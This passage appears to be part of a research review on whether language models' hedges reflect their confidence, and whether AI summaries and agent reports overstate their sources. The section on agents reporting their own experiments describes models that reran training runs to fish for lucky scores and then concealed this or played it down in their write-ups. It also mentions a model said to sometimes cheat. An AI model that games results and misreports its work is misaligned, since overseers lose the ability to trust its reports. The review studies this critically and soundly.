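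A hesitant step in a trace also serves a different purpose from a hesitant answer. "Wait, maybe" can prompt the model to check its work, which may be useful even when the step was right. The scores average over the steps of the trace, so they don't show whether the final answer is hedged correctly. DeepSeek-R1-8B's steps averaged 0.68 for decisiveness on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which it got only 6% of the answers right. That isn't necessarily a fault, because many steps in a failed solution can be correct.

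### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning for the model

A low faithfulness score could mean that a model uses hedges differently from people. Suppose it writes "perhaps" whenever nine out of ten repeated answers agree. Readers would underestimate its confidence, but anyone who learned the model's habits could correct for them. Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan tested for such habits in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

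They define a hedge's *marker internal confidence* as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge:

MIC of a hedge = (sum of the model's confidence in each sentence containing the hedge) ÷ (number of such sentences).

The definition doesn't refer to human readers. The figure is specific to one model and one set of questions. A consistent model would have roughly the same figure for "likely" on every set.

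Liu and Cohan calculated MICs for 13 models, from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 11 datasets, including obscure trivia, school science, logical inference and spotting false statements. The models had to answer briefly, with at most one hedge per sentence. Another model picked out the hedges and merged close variants, and Liu and Cohan kept only hedges that appeared at least ten times. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

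To test stability, they used a hedge's MIC from one batch of questions to predict the model's confidence when it used the same hedge in another batch. When both batches came from the same dataset, the predictions were off by an average of 0.12 across the 13 models, with a range of 0.08 to 0.16. When the batches came from different datasets, the average error rose to 0.20, with a range of 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error increased the most, from 0.11 to 0.26.

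The results for Qwen3-32B show how far the meaning of a hedge can shift. Each figure is the model's average confidence when it used the hedge:

| Hedge | Obscure trivia (PopQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
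| apparently | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" in an answer about school science went with much more confidence than "probably" in an answer about obscure trivia. Someone who learned what the model's hedges meant on one subject would therefore misread them on another. For 8 of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's MIC on a dataset and the model's accuracy there was 0.6 or higher. The models seem to use hedges partly to rank answers within a subject, while the confidence that each hedge reflects changes with the difficulty of the questions.

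The hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence within a dataset. Liu and Cohan found that the coefficient of variation of the MICs (their standard deviation divided by their mean) ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. With a coefficient of 0.2 and a mean of 0.7, a typical hedge's MIC is 0.14 from the mean. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1 on each task, so they had plenty of variation to express. Larger models had more stable hedges but didn't separate them any better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest prediction errors and tied for the narrowest spread. These results are probably related, because a model whose hedges all mean about the same thing is easy to predict.

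Liu and Cohan tested whether each model's hedges kept the same order across datasets. They ranked the hedges by MIC on every dataset and calculated the rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means the same order everywhere. The median across the 13 models was 0.77 with unhedged sentences included, which usually ranked near the top, and 0.39 without them. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 0.76 to 0.03 and GPT-5 from 0.83 to 0.33. Only Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B did not drop. Some reshuffling is inevitable when the averages are so close together, especially for hedges that appear only a few dozen times. Even so, for most of these models, whether a sentence is hedged is a more reliable signal than which hedge it uses.

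The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. Liu and Cohan told the models to provide "only your hedged answer", which probably led them to hedge on easy questions when they didn't need to. This would raise the confidence behind every hedge on the easier datasets, as in the columns for academic subjects and school science. A prompt that made hedging optional might produce fewer hedges, with clearer meanings. Liu and Cohan also tried another prompt on four models, telling each that it was an excellent judge of its own uncertainty. Such prompts have improved faithfulness as human readers would judge it, but in this test the confidence behind different hedges became even more similar.

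### How accurate the judge models are

Each faithfulness score depends on a judge model doing two tasks, and judges are much better at one of them, deciding whether answers contradict each other. In a check on 300 examples, Liu and Cohan's judge agreed with human labels on this task 98% of the time.

Judging decisiveness is harder. Liu and Cohan compared eight judge models' ratings of 800 texts of various lengths with human ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than GPT-5 (0.55). Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better on short sentences built around 16 standard phrases, where its average score for each phrase was within 0.08 of the median human answer. So the judges are more reliable for short answers like "Probably Leeds" than for a paragraph of medical advice.

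Some of the best agreement figures are also partly circular. Gani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between their judge and human readings of short hedged answers, but the judge's prompt included scored examples with some of the same phrases, such as "probably" at 0.689 and "about even" at 0.506. Yeh and colleagues report 0.85 for their three judges on human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected, but they had given the judges average ratings of hedges from the same source. Such examples are a sensible way to align a judge with people, but a fair test would use phrases the judge hasn't seen.

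A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because a judge could rank every phrase correctly and still rate them all 0.15 too high. If a judge's ratings are off by 0.15 on average, in either direction, a model whose wording matched its confidence perfectly would score only about 0.85. Random error in the confidence estimate would lower the score further. Two models whose scores differ by a few hundredths may therefore be equally faithful.

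The list of hedges can be wrong too. In Liu and Cohan's study, GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans "are often more hostile" to algae. The program recorded "often" as a hedge with a MIC of 0.89, while the model's confidence in that sentence was 0.25. Like Hyland's precise hedges, "often" limits how frequently something happens and indicates little about whether the writer believes the claim. Counting such words as expressions of doubt makes a model's hedging look less consistent than it is.

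### What resampling leaves out

Besides missing stable errors, resampling becomes harder to interpret as answers get longer. A new short answer either agrees or disagrees with the original, but a new long answer may not mention the point at all. Liu and Cohan count such an omission as half a contradiction. If a model adds a correct detail that none of its 20 other answers includes, its measured confidence in that detail is 0.5, even though none of them contradicts it. Under the formula of Yona and colleagues, the confidence would be 1. The choice of formula could therefore determine whether stating the detail without a hedge counts as faithful or badly overconfident.

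For reasoning models, keeping the earlier steps fixed hides any doubt about those steps. Suppose a model guesses in step 2 that a number is prime and bases the later steps on that guess. All ten continuations from step 5 may agree, giving a measured confidence of 1, even though the model might guess differently if it started again. The estimate based on hidden states is meant to carry earlier doubt forward, which may be one reason it gives different results. Resampling whole solutions and comparing only the final answers would capture the doubt, but it wouldn't show which step caused it.

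Resampling doesn't distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in knowledge, just as it doesn't distinguish a coin toss from a half-learned date. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that the two call for different wording, such as "It depends on what you meant" for an ambiguous question and "I don't recall" for a gap in knowledge. Yona and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by excluding ambiguous questions, but chatbot users often ask them. A model that answered an ambiguous question with "I think so, but I'm not sure" could get a perfect faithfulness score without telling the user that the question needed clarifying.

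## Measuring whether AI summaries and reports keep to their sources

A faithfulness score can't show whether a summary fits the paper behind it. To check that, evaluators compare the summary with the paper, usually in four steps:

1. Split the summary into separate claims, keeping each claim's hedges and limits.
2. Find the passages in the source that support or qualify each claim.
3. Grade the claim and those passages on the same scale, for example for certainty, causal content, scope and advice.
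4. Record whether the model kept the source's claim, strengthened it, weakened it or dropped it.

Suppose researchers write that coffee drinking "was associated with slightly lower depression scores" among the nurses they surveyed, and add that they can't tell which came first. A model summarises this as "Coffee lowers depression in nurses." The summary turns an association into a cause, extends the finding from the surveyed nurses to nurses in general, and omits both "slightly" and the warning about timing. Evaluators who only check the summary's claims against the source could easily miss the omitted warning. To catch it, they also need to check whether each of the source's claims appears in the summary.

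Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the source. A summary can match an abstract that overstates the paper, and a paper can match its own tables even though the researchers left out the runs that failed. Published tests check claims against anything from a single abstract to the code behind an experiment, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

### Summaries that broaden a finding

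Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models widen the scope of what they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. They coded each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

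| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a sample to a whole category (a "generic") | In patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats. | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats. |
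| From description to advice | The findings have implications for government communicators. | Government communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". |

A text with at least one broad conclusion counted as "generalized". Taking all the models together, the odds of such a conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The differences between models were large. This table covers the 100 medical abstracts, of which only 20 contained a broad conclusion to begin with:

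| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The Claude models did best, and none of them differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a broad conclusion in 40 summaries, twice as many as the originals had. That was only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee count among the models that overgeneralised. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept to the source.

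Telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely for every model tested with that prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds overall (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording of the warning. Lowering the temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks each word, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people can't do this, because chatbot websites rarely let them change the setting.

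To compare models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used the summaries that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries of the 100 medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the only models in this comparison. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would imply that about 68% of the models' summaries did, which is a little over twice as many. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

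Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by their fidelity to the source text, not by whether the evidence justified their conclusions. A model that correctly wrote "enoxaparin is more effective" based on other trials would still have been counted as overgeneralising, while a model that copied an unjustified generalisation would have passed. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. Because the coding recorded only whether a text contained such a conclusion, a summary of one of those abstracts could hardly score worse than its source.

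The coding also had no category for causal wording. One abstract reported that each healthy habit "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had previously had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each one "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, although the shift from association to cause matters much more. How much a generic broadens a claim also depends on the reader. *Generics in science communication* (2026) describes mismatches in how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements.

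### Recognising spin and resisting it

A model can keep an abstract's scope and tense exactly and still pass on its spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from Boutron's experiment with clinicians. Each pair has one version with spin and one without. Labels such as "treatment A" replace the drugs' names so that models can't use prior knowledge of them.

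The models first classified each abstract as containing spin or not. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%. A few models gave the same answer for every abstract.

The models then rated the treatment's benefit on the same scale as the clinicians. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. All 22 models shifted more than the clinicians, including those that were more than 80% accurate at detecting spin.

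Some of the shift may have been reasonable, because the two versions don't always contain the same results. In one pair, about an addition to a cervical examination, the spun abstract highlighted better detection among women with mildly abnormal test results, while the neutral version reported no significant difference across all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the neutral one. But the clinicians had read the same pairs, so selective reporting can't explain why the models' ratings shifted so much more than theirs.

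Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. They repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions of these abstracts without spin. The table shows how much spin raised the benefit rating on average.

| Prompt | Cancer abstracts | Other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rating, with the model's earlier verdict on whether there was spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
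| Rating, with the correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin first, then rate in the same answer | 1.14 | some reduction |

The models' own verdicts didn't help with the second set, probably because they were right only 60% of the time. The correct verdict helped on both sets, but using it requires someone who already knows the answer. Looking for spin first was the best practical option. It removed two thirds of the effect on the cancer abstracts, though the models still shifted more than the clinicians did.

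Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three models rated the treatments from these rewrites, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. The size of the gap depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which model rewrote the abstracts. Since all three raters were susceptible to spin and no patients took part, the result doesn't show how much the rewrites would mislead people.

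A model that can detect spin may therefore still be swayed by it. The likely reason is that a request for a rating or a summary doesn't prompt the model to check for spin. When the prompt asks for that check first, the model writes its verdict before the rest of its answer, so the verdict can influence what follows.

The models that Yun and colleagues tested are now old, but *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a similar gap in six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Users asked whether anyone had already studied a research question, and the models searched for related papers. For instance, GPT-6 Sol answered that a question about predicting what people will disclose had "substantially" been studied, but the paper it cited had examined other privacy settings with much more data on each user. When asked separately for a yes or no, the same model answered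 that the question had not been studied.

Zyskind graded each cited paper from 0 to 4 on how closely it answered the question. A paper got a 4 if it answered the question, a 3 if it differed from the question in one core part, such as the method or the outcome, and a 2 if it differed in several. A model overstated a paper if its answer implied a grade of at least 3 but an independent check gave the paper 2 or less.

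On 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, the models made 43 claims of a near match, 34 of them overstated. When asked to check the cited papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34. Zyskind also altered questions that published papers had answered. On questions with larger alterations, OpenAI's Astra and Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet made 138 overstated claims and later rejected 120 of them. They stood by 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with only one part altered, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

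More capable models tended to have a larger gap between their judgments and their answers. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the conference questions to be unstudied but made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, a standard measure of capability correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of these judgments and at 0.81 with the gap. Training a model to judge evidence better may therefore not improve its summaries much unless the training also rewards it for using that judgment when it writes.

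Asking the models to begin with their verdict raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, because the models still described the earlier papers just as strongly. Zyskind then built each answer from a template that combined the model's verdict with its separate checks of the papers, and the share rose to 92%. So the check has to cover each claim about a source as well as the overall conclusion.

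### Conclusions drawn from many sources

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Checking such a report one citation at a time can miss an overstated conclusion, because one source may support the conclusion while three others limit it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call it *smoothing* when an agent turns such mixed evidence into a conclusion stronger or broader than the sources justify.

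Their measure, SmoothScore, starts with a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one program searches every document the report cites for supporting evidence, and a second searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. Other prompts sort the evidence by topic, so that two findings about speed, for example, are grouped together even if they conflict. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat 3 as materially misleading and 4 as severe.

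They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. These are the results for the largest set, with 65 questions:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
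| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The Claude models smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT models, although earlier Claude models had done best in the test by Peters and Chin-Yee. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the results don't conflict, but how well a model does on short summaries doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on long reports.

Agents overstated their evidence in several recurring ways. One report combined three techniques that each make a model more efficient and concluded that together they would keep it fast at any size, though none of its sources had tested them together. Another claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces. Others left out the conditions under which a result held. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising seemed to encourage overstatement, perhaps because the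 agent had to pick a side and defend it.

These percentages are rough. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time. The judge model gave the same score as one of those people 56% of the time. When the judge gave a 3 or more, that person agreed that the conclusion was materially misleading in only 62% of cases. The judge may therefore be somewhat too strict, which would make all the percentages too high, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini.

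### Models that read only the abstract

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model often has only the abstract and can't report limitations that appear only in the full text. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, read about 14,000 full articles from eight journals and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the researchers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, including those on healthcare, electronics and agronomy, the discussion had the lowest average rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little.

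Thelwall infers that a model that saw only abstracts would be overconfident. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the model wrote no summaries and always saw the full article. It also rated all three sections in one answer, so its ratings may partly reflect a general expectation that discussions are cautious. All the journals came from one publisher, and Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones. Full papers also contain spin. In the heart trials that Khan and colleagues reviewed, spin was more common in the main text than in the abstract.

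Research agents may read even less than an abstract. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. In about two thirds of its reports, each system opened none of the pages it cited. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters and were rarely long enough to include a study's limitations.

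Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether more reading would help. They gave both systems the full text of the documents they had cited, or added instructions to match claims to the evidence, or did both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search with instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
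| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Neither change alone did much for Luna, but together they removed more than half of the smoothed conclusions in both systems. In one original report, the agent wrote that a model should protect what it has learned with soft limits and never by freezing parameters permanently. With both the documents and the instructions, it listed both methods because its sources supported both. The reports were no shorter and contained nearly as many conclusions. But SmoothScore measures only overstatement, so these results can't rule out that some conclusions became needlessly cautious.

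The instructions helped here, whereas the warning against inaccuracies backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The models here are newer, and the instructions addressed the strength of claims rather than accuracy in general. Developers should therefore test the exact wording of such a prompt on the model they plan to use.

### Checking an abstract against the rest of the paper

A tool that detects when an abstract overstates what its paper shows could warn a model before it repeats the claim. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built one for machine-learning research in *RIGOURATE*. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers from two leading conferences, then looked for evidence on each claim in the rest of the paper, including its tables and figures. Eight language models labelled the text, and a majority vote decided which sentences were claims and which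 passages were relevant.

The same eight models then scored how far each claim's wording went beyond the evidence, from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). Each model scored a claim once from the paper alone and again with each of the paper's peer reviews, since expert reviewers often point out missing experiments that a model would overlook. The reviews raised the average score by only 0.028, and the scores with and without them correlated at 0.79. But the reviews made the models agree more closely with one another.

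James and colleagues trained smaller models to find the evidence and predict the scores. They tried their best scoring model on four wordings of a finding about embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents sentences. The evidence was the same each time:

| Wording of the claim, shortened | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| Observations suggest that movement toward the origin is one of several dynamics at work. | 0.10 |
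| The embeddings move toward the origin during training, and more areas are now better defined. | 0.20 |
| The analyses indicate a consistent inward movement, which clarifies under-represented regions. | 0.60 |
| The researchers formally prove that training makes the embeddings converge at the origin. | 0.85 |

The order is sensible. "Formally prove" should score highest, since the experiments showed a trend and included no proof. Small differences between scores mean much less because the model's predictions were off by 0.153 on average. It could easily reverse the order of the first two claims but would rarely reverse the first and last.

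Fine-tuning raised the concordance coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the labels exactly, from 0.32 to 0.58. GPT-5-mini, a larger model without this training, reached 0.49. However, the labels came from language models, and the check against human judgment covered only 30 claims, rated by two evaluators with PhD-level expertise. Their agreement with the automatic scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62, but with so few claims the true figure could be much higher or lower.

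The papers were also unusual because James and colleagues kept only those whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. They warn that the tool may need changes for other fields, and that a high score should lead people to look more closely at a paper rather than reject it. The retrieval step may be the most useful part for a developer, since it could place the relevant results next to each claim before a model summarises it.

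### Agents that report on their own experiments

When an AI agent writes up its own experiments, it chooses which results go into the paper. Comparing the abstract with the rest of the paper can't reveal a run the agent never mentioned.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for post-training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Their results were compared with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training speed, Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement. Fable 5 reported an improvement but achieved no real one.

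Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. This is the best-of-20 problem on a larger scale. The logs show that both agents had identified the problem in their reasoning, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol did not mention them.

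The write-ups also made the methods look newer than they were. The agents explained their mechanisms at length, though these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work their reasoning had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A program that checked each sentence on its own might therefore have passed most of them. These omissions resemble the spin in reports of trials that found no significant effect.

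Newer models had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing the paper's method. Its write-up did not mention the method, though Astra had searched the starting code for the method by name. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, but that change accounted for little of its score.

Epoch's test shows that current models can overstate their results in ways that take an expert some work to uncover, but it covers only a handful of projects on one task, so it can't show how often agents do this. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in Sol's system card, which describes its pre-release tests, that the model sometimes cheats. Cheating on a task and concealing it in the report are separate failures, and a useful measurement would count both. An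 agent that reruns an experiment thirty times and reports all thirty runs has wasted computing time but hasn't misled anyone.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 study, warns against relying on a single automated reviewer, though automated review is an obvious way to check large numbers of papers written by AI agents. The study also had reviewers examine the other files the agents left with their papers, which exposed further failures.

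Chen, Zhao and colleagues automate part of that work in *FABSCORE*. Their program extracts each numerical result and figure label from an AI-written paper as a separate claim and checks it against the paper's code. This should catch invented numbers, but it would be less likely to catch what Fable 5 and Sol did, because their best scores came from real runs. To catch that, the evaluator has to compare the number of runs in the report with the number in a complete log, kept by a system that the agent can't edit.

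## Training hedges to follow confidence: prompts, fine-tuning and rewriting

Models rarely match their hedges to their confidence on their own, but developers can intervene by changing a model's instructions, adjusting its hidden states while it writes, or retraining its parameters. They can also have a second model edit its answers. These methods change the wording of the answers without adding to the model's knowledge.

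### Prompting

The easiest way to get better hedges is to ask for them. *MetaFaith* tested this with 16 models, now several generations old, on ten sets of questions. With no request to express uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several short requests, chosen separately for each model and question set, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. More elaborate prompts, including ones with worked examples, step-by-step instructions or promises of a reward, added at most 0.08 to a model's average on three of the sets, and no single prompt worked everywhere.

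MetaFaith is also a method in which one model writes instructions for another. A developer uses a master prompt to ask a capable model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the tests) for instructions that encourage *metacognition*, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The instructions that worked best describe the second model as an excellent judge of its own certainty and give examples of hedges. The developer puts the instructions in the second model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. The method changes nothing else, so it also works on models whose parameters are secret.

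MetaFaith raised a model's average score by up to 0.24 compared with a basic request to hedge. Human raters preferred its answers to those from the basic request in 83% of comparisons. The table shows scores on the PopQA trivia questions with instructions that GPT-4o wrote. The middle column is for instructions that gave examples of hedges but did not mention metacognition.

| Model | Basic request | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith |
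|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The paper calls the metacognitive framing crucial, but the examples alone produced about half to four fifths of the gain. None of these scores exceeds 0.75, which a model could reach by using the same hedge every time, so they don't show that the hedges follow the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan found that a similar prompt made the confidence behind different hedges more alike, which is another reason to doubt that hedges follow confidence.

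Prompting also relies on the model following instructions well, which may be why the smallest model in the table ended with the lowest score. Several of the same researchers later compared MetaFaith with a newer method of their own in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026). MetaFaith raised Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness on ten question sets from 0.54 to 0.63, but about two thirds of that rise came from a single set of school science questions, on which the model had started at 0.07. The model's score fell by 0.10 on two other sets.

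In this comparison, MetaFaith lowered the share of correct answers from 55% to 51% for Qwen3-8B and from 31% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B. *MetaFaith* had reported little loss of accuracy relative to the basic request. The drops are small, but they matter because the instruction was meant to change only the wording.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's hidden states as it writes, without changing its parameters. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in those states that controls verbal uncertainty, or how doubtful the model sounds. They define verbal uncertainty as 1 minus decisiveness.

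They had three open models answer trivia questions, and a judge model scored how doubtful each answer sounded. They then took the questions with the most and least doubtful answers and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each question. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction:

direction = average state before doubtful answers − average state before confident answers.

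After scaling the direction to a length of 1, they added a multiple of it, α, to the hidden states while the model wrote:

new state = old state + α × direction.

Positive values of α made the answers more doubtful, negative values made them more assertive, and larger values in either direction had a larger effect. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets, so it seems to reflect doubt in general rather than the topics of the first set.

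In Ji and colleagues' tests, how doubtful a model sounded was only loosely related to how uncertain it was. They measured uncertainty by grouping the model's sampled answers by meaning and calculating how widely they were spread across the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and verbal uncertainty averaged 0.34 over the three question sets and was only 0.05 on PopQA. If a model can sound sure while its answers vary widely, a developer can correct its tone separately from its uncertainty.

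To do so, they set α to the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and steered the answers that a detector flagged as probably wrong. They kept α at zero or above, so this version can add doubt to an overconfident answer but can't remove a needless hedge. The table gives averages over the three question sets, before and after steering. Hedged wrong answers were rare before steering.

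| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers after steering | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

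Confident errors fell in every model, and few correct answers were lost. But Ji and colleagues wanted hedged answers instead of refusals, and in three of the four models refusals rose by more than hedged errors did. The direction may therefore run from assertion through hedging to "I don't know", with the model often pushed past hedging to refusal.

Some of the benefit also came from pushing the model's activations in any direction. On PopQA, random pushes of the same size cut Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 33.7% to 28.8%, while pushes along the doubt direction cut them to 21.6%. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the two results were much closer, with random pushes cutting confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1% and the doubt direction cutting them to 19.0%.

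Steering requires access to hidden states, so only developers can use it on most commercial models. Measuring the spread of answers also requires sampling several for every question. A *probe*, a small program that predicts the spread from the hidden state, avoids the sampling but works less well, reducing confident errors on PopQA only to 29.7%. All of these tests used answers about a sentence long, so they don't show how steering would affect a long report with both firm and doubtful claims.

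### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on hedged answers runs into the bootstrapping paradox, because a fixed hedge may not fit what the model has learned. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, deal with this by building the examples from the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), needs a set of questions but no correct answers:

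1. Ask the model each question ten times.
2. Compare each answer with the other nine, and calculate the share that don't contradict it.
3. Look up a hedge for that share in a fixed table.
4. Add the hedge to the answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers, with a balanced number from each level of confidence.

The table of hedges comes from a review of studies on how people interpret such phrases:

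| Share of answers without a contradiction | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | impossible |
| 0.1–0.2 | almost impossible |
| 0.2–0.3 | unlikely |
| 0.3–0.4 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.4–0.55 | possible |
| 0.55–0.7 | likely |
| 0.7–0.8 | quite likely |
| 0.8–0.9 | very likely |
| 0.9–1 | certain |

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a composer was born and answers Leeds seven times, York twice and Hull once. Three of the other nine answers contradict each "Leeds", so its confidence is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67, and the training example becomes "It is likely that the composer was born in Leeds." Eight of the other nine contradict each "York", so its confidence is about 0.11 and the example becomes "It is almost impossible that the composer was born in York." All nine contradict "Hull", so its confidence is 0 and its example uses "impossible".

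The less common answers stay in the data because training should not change how often the model gives each answer. It should still answer Leeds about seven times in ten, but with a suitable hedge on whichever city it names. Eikema and colleagues checked this by sampling new answers to the PopQA questions after training. The mix of answers differed from the original model's only slightly more than two batches from the original model differed from each other.

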